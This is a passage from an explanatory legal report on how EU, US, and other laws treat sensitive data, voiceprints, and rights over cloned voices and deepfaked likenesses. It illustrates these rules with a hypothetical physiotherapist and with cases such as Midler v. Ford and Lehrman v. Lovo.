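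The speaker embedding is the hardest case. An embedding from an encoder built for speaker verification probably meets the definition of biometric data, since it results from technical processing and could confirm that a recording is of Mara. But Article 9 covers biometric data only when someone processes it "for the purpose of" uniquely identifying a person, and a person cloning Mara's voice already knows whose voice it is and is processing the data to imitate her. On the plain wording, then, the embedding may be biometric data without being special category data.

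Regulators have not closed this gap. In its 2021 guidelines on voice assistants, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national authorities, described voice data as inherently biometric but still tied Article 9 to the purpose of identification. The design of the system also matters more than it should. Two tools could make equally convincing copies of Mara's voice but raise different legal questions, because systems like VALL-E, which use no speaker embedding, may produce nothing that resembles a voiceprint.

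The finished fake is personal data about Mara because it presents her as its subject. It can also be special category data. If the fake has her confess to an addiction, it contains health information about her, even though that information is false.

The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity, so it doesn't apply to a cousin who clones her voice for a joke at a birthday dinner. The Court of Justice decided in *Lindqvist* (2003) that publishing to an unlimited audience online is not a household activity, so the cousin loses the exemption by posting the clip publicly. Fraudsters have no exemption either, but they are unlikely to comply with Article 9.

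### When a harmless fact reveals a sensitive one

Three rulings of the Court of Justice have widened the special categories to include facts that point to a sensitive trait only indirectly.

Case C-184/20 concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required the head of a publicly funded organization to declare private interests. The country's ethics commission published these declarations online, and they could include the name of a spouse or partner. A name isn't special category data, but readers could deduce the declarant's sexual orientation from it. The court decided in August 2022 that publishing data from which such a trait can be deduced counts as processing special category data.

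The court went further in July 2023, in case C-252/21, which concerned the data that Meta collects about Facebook users' visits to other websites and apps. Visiting a dating site or a health forum can reveal something that Article 9 protects. The court decided that it does not matter whether the information is correct or whether the company wanted it. It also decided that if a company gathers sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them when collecting them, the ban applies to the whole set even if only one item is sensitive, unless an exception applies.

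In case C-21/23, from October 2024, the court treated orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data because it was reasonably probable that the medicines were for the customer, even though they might have been for somebody else.

These rulings help Mara more than the rules on photos do. Her posts about back pain are health data about whoever wrote them. Once a program links the forum account to her profile, whoever runs it is processing health data about a named person, and Article 9 applies even if each page was harmless by itself. If the program picks the wrong physiotherapist, the operator is processing health data about that person instead, because information need not be correct to count as health data.

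The rulings set no threshold for how strong an inference has to be before data counts as sensitive. The Lithuanian case involved a deduction that any reader could make from one name. Language models can make much less direct ones, such as inferring political alignment from conversations about other subjects. If a trait counts as revealed whenever a good model could guess it, most people's posting histories are special category data, and a company could hardly store an ordinary web forum without breaking the ban.

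### What "manifestly made public" excuses

One of the ten exceptions in Article 9 covers sensitive data that the person has "manifestly made public". This exception matters for what people post about themselves, because a company that scrapes a profile will naturally argue that its owner made the data public.

The court reads the exception narrowly. In the Meta case it asked whether the person had intended, explicitly and by a clear affirmative action, to make the data accessible to the general public. Visiting a website does not pass that test. Clicking a "like" or "share" button passes it only if the user has knowingly chosen settings that show the click to an unlimited number of people.

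The exception covers only sensitive data that people have made public themselves. Mara's clips clearly meet that condition, because she put them on an open page for strangers to watch. If she mentions in one of them that she had back surgery, a company can rely on the exception for that statement. It can't rely on the exception for a photo of her at a religious festival that a friend posted. The exception also doesn't cover a template of her face made from a picture she published, because she didn't publish the measurements used to recognize her.

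Mara chose to post on the forum, where anyone can read her posts, but she used a pseudonym so that readers would not know they were hers. She has therefore made public that some physiotherapist has back pain, but not that she is that physiotherapist. Under the court's test, a company that identifies her probably could not use the exception for the link between her and the posts.

The October 2024 ruling in case C-446/21 supports that reading. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion. The court accepted that he might have made that fact manifestly public by doing so, but decided that his remark did not allow Meta to process other data about his sexual orientation, gathered from outside its platform, to show him personalized advertising.

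The exception lifts only the Article 9 ban. A company using Mara's remark about her surgery still needs an ordinary legal ground and must follow the GDPR's other principles, including data minimization.

### Where the Digital Omnibus stands

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing several of these rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus. A leaked earlier draft would have limited the stricter protection to data that reveal a sensitive trait directly, which would have undone the Lithuanian ruling. The final proposal dropped this limit and left the definition of special categories unchanged, according to Brandstätter (2025), *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched*.

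The Commission proposed a new definition of personal data. Information would not be personal for an organization that could not itself identify the person, even if somebody else could. The Commission justified this with a September 2025 ruling on pseudonymized data, in which codes or other substitutes replace names. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published the proposed wording. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, objected strongly. According to Lexgo's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they feared that companies would arrange their data flows to fall outside the GDPR.

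The Council of the EU, in which the member states' governments negotiate, deleted the new definition in a February 2026 draft and agreed its final position on October 21. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the Council kept the existing definition, while Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, describes a relative definition, meaning one that depends on who holds the data. Both descriptions are fair, because the wording of the definition stays the same but a new Article 25a brings back part of the Commission's idea, as Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus*. Under that article, pseudonymized data are not personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people behind them, but they become personal again if the recipient passes them to somebody who can.

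Suppose a research firm buys posts from Mara's forum with codes in place of usernames. If the firm cannot identify who wrote them, it may hold the posts as non-personal data. But as deanonymization gets easier, a firm that has not identified the writers will increasingly be one that could have done so if it had tried. The EDPB will have to specify in its guidance how much effort a recipient is assumed to be capable of.

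The Council also kept two new exceptions for special categories.

After the Meta ruling on mixed collections, anyone who trains a model on pages from the open web has a legal problem, because some of those pages will mention illnesses or religious beliefs. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, argues that such incidental collection is practically unavoidable at that scale and that legislators must address it. Under the Council's text, as Cornelißen describes it, sensitive data is allowed in the training set only incidentally and as a residue. A developer who finds such data must delete it or, where that is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

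In the Council's March consultation, Latvia objected that an exception for a single technology undermines the principle that the GDPR applies to all technologies alike. Spain proposed requiring regular checks of the safeguards and a formal impact assessment, and listed automated filtering among the measures a developer could take.

The second exception covers biometric verification, where a system checks a person's claimed identity by comparing them with a single stored template. It applies when both the biometric data and the means of verification stay under that person's sole control, as when someone unlocks their own phone with their face. A bank that keeps its customers' voiceprints on its own servers would not qualify.

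Neither exception has much effect on cloning. The training exception would let a developer keep, among millions of clips, one in which Mara mentions her surgery. If a stranger uploaded the same clip to a cloning service, the exception would probably not apply, because the May draft that Barczentewicz analyzed expressly excluded data collected through prompts while a system is in use.

The fiercest argument is about ordinary personal data. The Council's new Article 88 bis lets developers and operators of AI rely on legitimate interest, without consent. noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement by the campaign group that Schrems founded, calls this a "digital expropriation" and argues that it would make nearly any use of personal data for AI automatically lawful. Cornelißen reads the article more mildly, because that legal ground still requires weighing the company's interest against the person's and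 still includes the right to object. noyb answers that the safeguards named in the article would apply anyway, so the Council has added a permission and no new protection. noyb seems right about the safeguards, but whether the permission is as broad as it fears depends on how strictly authorities and courts continue to weigh those interests. The Commission's version included an unconditional right to object, which is stronger than the ordinary right the Council refers to.

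None of this is law yet, and the European Parliament has to adopt its own position before talks can start. Rijo reports that the file has drawn more than 1,000 amendments in Parliament. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament's position in February 2027. He reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's text, but the German objections he and Cornelißen describe were more about trade secrets, cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment than about sensitive data.

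### Published data in US law

The United States has no general federal privacy law, but about twenty states have passed their own. Most of these acts exempt "publicly available" information, and the exemption is broad. Virginia's, for example, covers government records and any information that a business reasonably believes the consumer has lawfully made available to the general public, unless the consumer restricted it to a specific audience. If Mara practiced in Virginia, her headshot, clips and profile would mostly fall outside the act, and a company could collect them without giving her the rights that apply to other data. The exemption is meant to protect free speech, because a law that restricted the use of public facts could also restrict reporting on them.

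California's act goes further and excludes publicly available information from sensitive data, even if it is of a kind the act lists as sensitive. But biometric information that a business collects about a consumer without the consumer's knowledge does not count as publicly available. So a company that computes a voiceprint from Mara's clips to recognize her, without her knowledge, could not defend itself by saying that the clips were public.

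State laws differ on voiceprints made from recordings. Virginia's definition of biometric data names voiceprints but excludes audio and video recordings and any data generated from them. Since voiceprints are normally made from recordings, it is unclear which ones the definition covers. Connecticut's 2022 act has a similar exclusion, but it does not apply to data generated to identify a specific individual, which is similar to the GDPR's purpose test.

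Illinois has the strictest and oldest of these laws, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. A company must give written notice and obtain a written release before it collects a fingerprint, a voiceprint, a retina or iris scan, or a scan of hand or face geometry. Individuals can sue, and the act sets damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit over software that suggested names for the faces in users' photos.

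The act excludes photographs, but several courts have applied it to face scans that companies made from photographs. Recital 51 makes a similar distinction between a picture and its technical processing. The act has no exemption for material that the person published.

Unlike under Article 9, coverage under the Illinois act does not depend on why the company made the scan. That makes the act a better fit for cloning, where the purpose is imitation. But in *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the act did not cover "face signatures" that Facebook computed for people without accounts, because the signatures could not identify anyone. By that reasoning, an embedding from a speaker verification encoder would probably count as a voiceprint, because the encoder distinguishes speakers. A company whose cloning system produced only audio tokens could argue that it had never made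 a voiceprint.

The same ten seconds of Mara's speech could be ordinary personal data in Dublin, fall outside the privacy act in Richmond, and be the source of a voiceprint for which she could claim $1,000 in damages in Chicago.

### Should sensitivity be a list?

The GDPR and most US state privacy acts define sensitive data by *fixed categories*. Governments and employers have repeatedly used religion, ethnicity, health and sexuality to persecute or exclude people, and the damage is hard to repair. Defenders of fixed categories therefore argue that the law should restrict such data before anyone misuses them. They add that, with a list, companies know in advance what they may not collect and victims don't have to prove harm.

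Defining sensitive data by a list of traits is difficult because those traits can be inferred from other data. If ordinary posts can reveal political views, and a partner's name can reveal sexual orientation, then counting all data that reveals a listed trait as sensitive would cover nearly everything, while a narrower rule would be easy to evade. The list also doesn't cover the harm in Mara's case, since a face and a voice are enough for impersonation without revealing any listed trait.

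A defender can answer that data should count as sensitive only when someone infers something sensitive from it. Forum posts would be ordinary data until somebody processes them in a way that actually reveals a health condition or a political view, and the strict rules would apply from then on. The list could also include the missing entries, such as embeddings computed to imitate a person. The first change would narrow what the Court of Justice has decided, at least on a broad reading. The second would still leave out systems that copy a voice without computing an embedding.

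### Or should it depend on use and harm?

Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, rejects the list of special categories altogether in *Data Is What Data Does* (2024). He argues that modern analysis can turn almost any data into sensitive data, so no stable boundary exists, and that harm comes from what people do with data and rarely from the kind of data it is. A home address, for example, is harmless when a delivery company has it but dangerous when a violent former partner does, and no list of special categories includes it. Solove concludes that protection should be proportionate to the harm and risk of each collection or use.

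A rule based on use is appealing because it can treat the same photo differently in different settings. Mara's headshot needs no special protection on her booking page, but it needs a good deal in a face-swapping app.

The Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank whose members are mostly large companies, has made a similar-looking proposal in the Omnibus debate. Its *Simplification that Delivers* (2026) argues that actual use, intent and risk of harm should trigger the rules on special categories. Under the Meta ruling, a company's aim is irrelevant. Making intent relevant would relieve a company of those rules if it collects revealing data without meaning to learn anything from them, even though a thief who copied its database would still learn a great deal.

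The best objection to Solove is that nobody knows how data will be used when it is collected. A clip can sit harmlessly on a server for years before somebody feeds it to a cloning system, and by then it is too late to ask for consent. A rule based on risk also relies on companies to judge their own risks, and they have an incentive to find them low.

Solove answers that categories only look simple. Each list of sensitive data is already a crude prediction about harm, and deciding what it covers takes as much judgment as assessing risk, as the disputes over inferred data show. EU law also requires companies to assess risk before high-risk processing. This is a fair reply about how hard the judgment is, but it does less to answer the worry about who makes it. That worry is a reason for stronger regulators whether the law relies on categories or on risk.

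### The context in which someone shared it

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology at Cornell Tech, defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information, an idea she calls contextual integrity. She set it out in a 2004 article and developed it in *Privacy in Context* (2010). Every social setting has norms about who may pass what information to whom. Nissenbaum describes a flow by its subject, sender, recipient, type of information and "transmission principle", the terms on which the information passes. For example, a patient tells a physiotherapist about an injury in confidence. If the physiotherapist passes the same information to the patient's employer, that flow is inappropriate.

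On this view, the question is whether a use of data breaches the norms under which the data were shared, not whether the data are public or sensitive in themselves. Mara shared her clip with patients and possible patients so that they could do an exercise or decide whether to book. When somebody extracts her voice from it to phone those patients, the recipient, the purpose and the terms have all changed. This breaches those norms, whether or not the clip was public and whether or not her voice is on a list of sensitive data. The same analysis applies to her pseudonymous account, which she used on the understanding that other clinicians would not know who she was.

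EU law already contains part of this idea. The GDPR's purpose limitation principle bars a company from reusing data in ways incompatible with the purpose for which it collected them. The Schrems ruling also fits, since it found that a remark at a panel discussion did not permit advertising profiling.

The objection is that the open web has no agreed norms. Search engines copy pages, strangers quote them, archives keep them, and many people who post know this, so a scraper can claim that copying is the norm. If norms come from established practice, a practice that companies keep up long enough may become acceptable just because it is common.

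Nissenbaum anticipated the second point. She treats a breach of existing norms as a reason for suspicion, then asks whether the new flow of information serves the values and purposes of the setting better than the old one. Copying Mara's clip into a search index helps patients find her. Cloning her voice to deceive them damages the trust the clip was meant to build, however common cloning becomes. The test gives clear answers in those two cases, but it is less clear about using her clips as a tiny part of a training set, where people disagree about what the open web is for. A company would also struggle to apply it to a million pages from a million different settings.

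### Regulating outputs instead

The last answer is to leave data categories as they are and restrict what people make from the data. The argument is that the inputs to an impersonation are ordinary, useful and already public, so restricting them would burden everybody who posts a video. The source is also often unknown, as it was for the school principal Eric Eiswert, so a rule about sources would have helped him little. The harmful output, such as a fake recording or a fake nude image of a woman who posted a selfie, is easy to identify.

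The EU has begun to legislate this way alongside the GDPR. The part of the Digital Omnibus that amends the EU's AI Act, which Cornelißen reports has been in force since July 2026, includes a ban on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and on non-consensual intimate images, according to Barczentewicz. The status of the photo that somebody started from plays no part in it. (Rights over digital replicas follow the same logic and are the subject of the next section.)

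An output rule misses inference. A stalker could work out Mara's street from the view in a clip, or an insurer could quietly link her to the posts about back pain and raise her premium, without generating anything that anybody else would see. The rule can also come too late for fakes, because by the time one is discovered, thousands of people may have heard it and its maker may be untraceable.

Supporters can answer part of this objection by treating decisions as outputs. Mara can see the insurer's higher premium, and a rule against basing it on inferred health data would apply, provided she could find out how the insurer set the price. Supporters can also put duties on the companies that supply the tools, which are easier to find than the users and can block a request before a fake exists. Neither measure would apply to the stalker, but a private person who looks up an address and tells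 no one may well fall under the household exemption, and then the GDPR's rules on data would not apply to him either.

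## What rights do people have over copies of their voice and likeness?

In the United States, most of the law on fakes grew out of the right of publicity, a right under state law to control commercial use of one's name, image, voice or likeness. Courts developed it in disputes over companies' use of famous people in advertising. Newer laws in the US and elsewhere also protect people who aren't famous and cover more than advertising, but nearly all apply only after someone publishes the copy.

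### The commercial that sounded like Bette Midler

In 1985 the advertising agency Young & Rubicam was making commercials for Ford with hit songs from the 1970s. It had a license for the song "Do You Want to Dance", which Bette Midler had recorded, but Midler's manager refused to let her sing it. The agency then hired one of Midler's former backup singers, Ula Hedwig, and told her to sound as much like the record as possible. People who heard the commercial told Midler they thought it was her.

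Bette Midler sued over a Ford commercial in which another singer, Ula Hedwig, imitated her voice. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), a federal appeals court held that Midler had a claim under California's judge-made law. The court reasoned that a seller who deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product takes something that belongs to the singer. Copyright didn't help her because it protects recordings and songs but not a voice, and California's publicity statute didn't apply because it covered only the use of a person's own voice. A jury later awarded her $400,000 against the advertising agency.

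The decision matters for voice cloning because the court treated the imitation as a taking even though the commercial contained no sound from any Midler recording. But the rule protects only famous professional singers against sellers who imitate them. The court had no reason to consider toolmakers, because a human singer did the imitation. Mara could not use the rule, because her voice is not widely known.

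### Tennessee, California and New York

Tennessee's ELVIS Act (Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act), in force since July 2024, protects every individual, famous or not. It defines a voice as a sound that people can readily attribute to a particular person, whether real or simulated. The act forbids using a person's voice or likeness in advertising without consent, and forbids making them available to the public in other ways if the publisher knows that the person has not agreed. Toolmakers are liable only if the primary purpose or function of their tool is to produce a person's voice or likeness without authorization. The maker of a general voice-cloning service can therefore argue that its tool is meant for customers who have permission.

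California's publicity statute protects any living person, but only against uses on products or in advertising. Since *Midler*, it has been doubtful whether the statute covers imitations. A cloned voice is a harder case than the sound-alike singer in *Midler*, because no second person is speaking and the software derives the voice from real recordings. The rule for the dead is clearer. Under a 2024 law, anyone who produces or distributes a digital replica of a deceased personality in a film or sound recording needs the heirs' consent, with exceptions for uses such as news and satire. Neither statute has a general rule for makers of the software, although a 2025 law makes companies liable if they knowingly help keep deepfake pornography services running.

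New York's rule is much older. Sections 50 and 51 of its Civil Rights Law, which date from 1903, forbid using a living person's name, picture or voice for advertising or trade without written consent. Separate provisions cover digital replicas of dead performers. (California and New York also void some contract clauses that let an employer replace a performer with a replica, as described in the section on working in public.) The 1903 sections do not mention toolmakers, but a toolmaker that sells a clone of somebody's voice is itself using that voice for trade. Two voice actors relied on this argument in the most important American case on voice cloning so far.

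### Lehrman v. Lovo

Lovo, a company in Berkeley, California, sold a subscription service that turned text into speech. The account below comes from the complaint by Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, two voice actors in New York. Judge J. Paul Oetken's *Opinion and Order* (2025) assumed the complaint was true, as a judge must when deciding whether a case can go ahead, so no court has tested these facts.

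Lovo approached both actors through the freelance marketplace Fiverr without giving its name. In October 2019, a user whom the actors later identified as one of Lovo's founders asked Sage to record what he called test scripts for radio ads, and told her that nobody outside would hear them. She was paid $400. In May 2020, another user hired Lehrman to record for "research purposes". Lehrman asked for and received a guarantee that the recordings would not be used for anything else, and was paid $1,200.

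The actors later heard a podcast episode of *Deadline Strike Talk* with an artificial narrator who sounded exactly like Lehrman. The voice came from Lovo, which was selling it to subscribers as "Kyle Snow". Lovo also offered a clone of Sage's voice, "Sally Coleman". It had played her real and cloned voices side by side in a pitch to investors, which it posted on YouTube. When the actors' lawyers complained, Lovo answered that it had permission, that the two voices sold very little and that it had withdrawn them. The actors dispute that Lovo withdrew them.

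They sued in May 2024, for themselves and on behalf of other voice actors. In July 2025 Oetken let part of the case continue.

| Claim | Result in July 2025 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Continued | The Fiverr messages plausibly formed a contract that limited use of the recordings |
| New York Civil Rights Law, sections 50 and 51 | Continued | The law covers taking somebody's voice for trade |
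| New York consumer protection law | Continued | The actors had adequately alleged deceptive business practices |
| Copyright in Sage's original recordings | Continued | Lovo had used the recordings themselves |
| Copyright, for the cloned voices | Dismissed | A new recording that imitates an old one does not copy it |
| Copyright, for training on the recordings | Dismissed, with permission to try again | The complaint did not explain well enough how training infringed copyright |
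| Federal trademark law, false association | Dismissed | The actors' voices are what they sell, not a sign of who made a product |
| Federal trademark law, false advertising | Dismissed | The actors had not identified a concrete false statement or a plausible competitive injury |

The trademark claim came closer to succeeding than the table shows. Lovo argued that a voice can never work like a trademark and that the law protects only celebrities. Oetken rejected both arguments and found it plausible that voice actors are well enough known for buyers to be misled. The claim still failed because a trademark has to identify where a product comes from, and a voice actor's voice is the product itself.

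The copyright ruling matters more for people who publish recordings. US copyright covers the particular sounds fixed in a recording. As the law firm Fredrikson explains, section 114(b) of the Copyright Act excludes an "independent fixation of other sounds", even if those sounds mimic the original. Cloned audio fits this exclusion because a cloning system generates new sound instead of splicing together pieces of the sample. Older unit-selection systems joined fragments of real recordings, so they would have been easier to challenge under copyright. Copyright does not cover a voice before it is recorded either, because a voice is not a work that somebody has created and fixed.

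Copyright may still protect the sample. If Mara films her own clips, she normally owns the copyright in them, and a person who uploads one to a cloning service makes a copy of it. That could support a claim about the upload but not about the fake. The copier might argue fair use, and in the United States Mara would have to register the copyright before suing. She also lacks the written promise that Lehrman and Sage had from the person who took their recordings.

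The actors filed a new complaint on July 31, 2025, and Lovo asked the judge to dismiss the revised claim about training, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that tracks AI lawsuits. The hearing planned for June 16, 2026, never took place. On May 27, Lovo filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a trustee sells a company's assets to pay its creditors, and Oetken suspended the case the next day. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788. The liabilities figure presumably excludes anything the actors might win.

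The July 2025 ruling is therefore persuasive but limited. It shows that a 1903 statute can plausibly cover an AI clone of a little-known person's voice, but no court has found Lovo liable. If one does, the company would have few assets to divide among a group that could include many voice actors.

### The federal law on intimate images

No federal statute gives Americans a general right over digital replicas of themselves. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, covers only intimate images. It criminalizes knowingly publishing such images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic computer-generated ones, and threatening to do so. The maximum sentence for publishing is two years in prison for images of adults and three years for images of minors.

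Since May 19, 2026, the act has also required sites that host users' posts to offer a way to report such images, remove them within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these requirements. The act gives victims no right to sue, but in January 2026 the Senate passed a separate bill, the DEFIANCE Act, that would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue.

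The 48-hour rule would have helped only some of the women whose photos Grok altered, because the act defines an intimate image as one that shows nudity or sexual conduct. A fake of a woman in a bikini generally falls outside that definition. The deadline is also slow compared with Grok, which posted nearly a million images of all kinds every 48 hours, on average, during that episode. The act covers only visual material, so it would not have applied to the faked recording of the school principal Eric Eiswert.

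Free-speech groups criticized the act because it gives people no procedure for restoring lawful posts that platforms remove. Platforms risk a federal penalty if they remove too little but are immune from liability if they remove too much in good faith.

### What the NO FAKES Act would add

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* would create the general right that federal law lacks. Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, introduced the current version in May 2026 with supporters from both parties, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved an amended text by voice vote on June 18. That text would give every person the right to authorize digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness, and the right would pass to their heirs.

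A person or company would be liable for two kinds of act:

- making an unauthorized replica available to the public, while knowing that it is unauthorized or deliberately avoiding that knowledge
- distributing a product or service that is primarily designed to copy specifically identified people without permission, has little other commercial use, or is promoted for that purpose

The second rule would cover an app sold as a way to speak in a named singer's voice, but not a service that clones any recording a user uploads. The bill explicitly protects makers of general tools from liability for replicas that their customers publish.

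Under the bill, an individual who published a fake would owe at least $5,000 per work, and a platform that made no good-faith effort to comply could owe up to $750,000 per work. Platforms would have to take down a reported replica as soon as practically feasible, though the bill sets no deadline in hours. Platforms built around users' posts would also have to block new uploads of the same file.

Under one amendment, someone whose computer-made character resembles a real person would not be liable if the resemblance is purely coincidental and the real person is not publicly known or has a likeness without commercial value. This would make little difference to Mara if somebody copied her on purpose, but she might have to argue about whether they did.

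The bill would leave in place most state laws on digital replicas that existed on January 2, 2025, including the ELVIS Act. It would override many later state laws that apply to replicas in expressive works, with exceptions for laws on sexual and election-related fakes.

### Would it silence lawful speech?

The bill exempts news, documentaries, commentary, satire and parody, unless the replica depicts sexually explicit conduct. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that several senators of both parties still voiced concerns in committee. Mike Lee, Republican of Utah, warned that the bill could inadvertently chill free speech. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, objected that the bill would encourage platforms to remove lawful content and that its procedure for restoring posts was unworkable.

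NetChoice represents companies that would have to pay for compliance, but the text supports much of its complaint. To contest the removal of a video, a satirist would have to give the platform a notarized signature, contact details and a statement under penalty of perjury. The platform could then choose whether to restore the video, but only after at least 14 days, when a joke about the week's news would be out of date. A person who claims that a replica is unauthorized could also have a court clerk issue a subpoena, without a judge's decision, ordering the platform to identify whoever posted it. Somebody who impersonates Mara should lose their anonymity, but a pseudonymous critic could lose it too.

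The bill contains some protection against abuse. Anyone who sends a notice without considering in good faith whether an exemption applies would owe at least $25,000. A platform that reasonably believed something was not a replica would owe only actual damages. These rules should deter some false claims, but a satirist would have to go to court to benefit from the first, and a platform would still be safest removing the video.

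The NO FAKES Act has broad support. TikTok and YouTube back it, and SAG-AFTRA, the union of American actors and broadcasters, collected more than 16,000 signatures for it. But on September 30, 2026, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who had voiced concerns in committee, blocked it on the Senate floor, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). On November 21, the head of the talent agency CAA was still urging Congress to pass it, as Galindo (2026) reports in *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act*. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

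### Denmark's bill and the objection to property

Denmark's culture minister, Zenia Stampe, reintroduced a bill on October 8, 2026 that would forbid sharing realistic digital imitations of a person's appearance or voice without consent. According to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026), the bill's main aim is to make platforms remove such imitations quickly, and Stampe hoped it could take effect at the new year. She said someone had taken a picture from her profile, which she had shot herself, and turned it into a video in which she seemed to speak.

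The bill would protect everybody and give artists' performances extra protection. It would still allow satire, parody and social criticism, unless they are misinformation that seriously endangers others, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). Stampe concedes that the line will be hard to draw and would leave it to the courts. The video of her may have been labeled as satire, so the courts could soon face that question.

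Critics object to putting this protection in copyright law. European legal systems usually treat control over one's face and voice as a personality right, which people have because they are people and which protects their dignity. Copyright is property that its owner can license or sell, so someone short of money might sign over control of their own face to a record company or employer. The objection is strongest for performers and young people, who often sign contracts with companies much more powerful than they are.

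Whether the right is called "property" matters less than either side suggests. The American bill calls its right a property right, yet a living person could not transfer it, even in bankruptcy, and no license could last longer than ten years. The label also has a practical use, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from most claims over what users post but not from claims under intellectual property law. The bill classes itself as an intellectual property law so that this exception applies. The most important question for a person like Mara is whether a contract can permanently take the right away from her, and a law can prevent that whether or not it calls the right property.

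### Britain, China and India

Britain has no general right of publicity. A celebrity can sue for "passing off" if a seller falsely suggests an endorsement, but only if customers recognize the celebrity's reputation. In its December 2024 consultation on copyright and AI, the government asked whether existing law gave enough protection against digital replicas, but did not commit to a new right. British actors raised the issue again in a letter in November 2026. Britain has gone further than the United States on intimate images. Since early 2026 it has been a crime in England and Wales to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, or to ask somebody to create one, even if nobody publishes it.

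China's Civil Code gives people rights over the making and publishing of their likeness, and extends similar protection to the voice. The Beijing Internet Court applied these rules in April 2024 to a voice actor surnamed Yin, who had recorded audiobooks. The company that owned the recordings passed them to a software company, which used them to build a text-to-speech product. The court found that listeners could recognize Yin in the artificial voice. It also held that the first company's copyright in the recordings did not entitle it to license Yin's voice for AI. The two companies had to pay 250,000 yuan, about $35,000. Yin and Lehrman had similar complaints, but Yin obtained a judgment because Chinese law gives people rights in the voice itself.

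Indian courts have developed similar protection without a specific statute, mostly for celebrities. In *Arijit Singh v. Codible Ventures* (2024), the Bombay High Court granted the singer an interim order against platforms that offered AI versions of his voice. The court took the preliminary view that offering a tool that converts any voice into a celebrity's, without the celebrity's permission, violates personality rights. This view is stricter on toolmakers than most American laws are, but the order was temporary and relied on Singh's fame.

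### Labels in the EU

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply in August 2026, instead requires companies that provide generative systems to mark the output in a form that software can detect. Those who use a system to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, though the duty is lighter for evidently artistic or satirical work.

Article 50 does not require consent, so a company could comply by labeling a fake Mara recommending a supplement, although it might still break data protection or advertising law. The duty to disclose also exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. It covers criminals, but they have good reason to ignore it. Labeling therefore does more to help honest publishers gain trust than to help victims. The act's recent ban on AI systems for non-consensual intimate images applies earlier in the process, because it covers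 the systems themselves as well as their use.

### Collection, copying or publication

The table sorts these laws by the stage at which they apply. The GDPR and the Illinois biometric act, both discussed in the previous section, are the main laws that restrict the collection of material, but neither fully covers cloning.

| Law or case | Collecting the sample | Making the copy | Publishing or using the copy |
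|---|---|---|---|
| *Midler v. Ford* (California) | No | No | Yes, to sell a product with a famous singer's voice |
| Tennessee, ELVIS Act | No | Only through tools made mainly for unauthorized copies | Yes |
| California, publicity statutes | No | Yes, for the dead | Yes, for the living only on products or in advertising |
| New York, sections 50 and 51 | No | No | Yes, for advertising or trade |
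| TAKE IT DOWN Act (US) | No | No | Yes, intimate images only |
| NO FAKES Act (US bill) | No | Only through tools aimed at specific people | Yes, if public |
| Denmark's bill | No | No | Yes |
| England and Wales, intimate-image offenses | No | Yes, intimate images only | Yes, intimate images only |
| China, Civil Code and the Yin case | Yes, when a company passed on recordings for AI use | Yes | Yes |
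| India, the Singh order | No | Through tools that offer a celebrity's voice | Yes |
| EU AI Act | No | Marking of output, and a ban on systems for intimate fakes | Disclosure, but no consent |

Most of these laws apply only at a late stage because the earlier stages are hard to detect and often innocent. Anyone may watch Mara's clip, and downloading it to do her exercises on a train looks the same as downloading it to copy her voice. The copying then happens on someone's own computer. Mara will probably learn of it only when a patient mentions the call or the video. Most of these rights depend on her complaint, so she cannot enforce them before then.

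Free speech is the other reason not to ban making any replica without consent. Such a ban would apply to a comedian trying out an impression at home and to a researcher testing a detector. Legislators in England and Wales banned the act of making only for intimate images, where innocent reasons for making one without consent are rare.

Companies that sell cloning tools could act sooner, for example by asking customers to prove that the speaker agrees. But the American laws and the NO FAKES bill mostly cover tools built for unauthorized copying, so they don't require a general-purpose cloning service to check. Requiring checks would do little about open models that people can run themselves.

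Even the NO FAKES Act, the broadest of the American proposals, would not cover every harm. A fraudster who phones one patient in Mara's voice probably makes nothing available to the public, so the act would not apply. The call is already a crime under fraud law, but that helps only if the police can find the caller.

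## Does data minimization help when a few seconds are enough?

Most of the rights in the previous section apply only after somebody has published a fake. Data minimization works earlier, by leaving less material to make a fake from. It still makes sense as a duty on companies that hold recordings of people. Advising Mara to minimize her data would do almost nothing to protect her voice, because she already has 40 minutes of speech online, but it could help keep her forum account separate from her name.

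### What the GDPR requires of organizations

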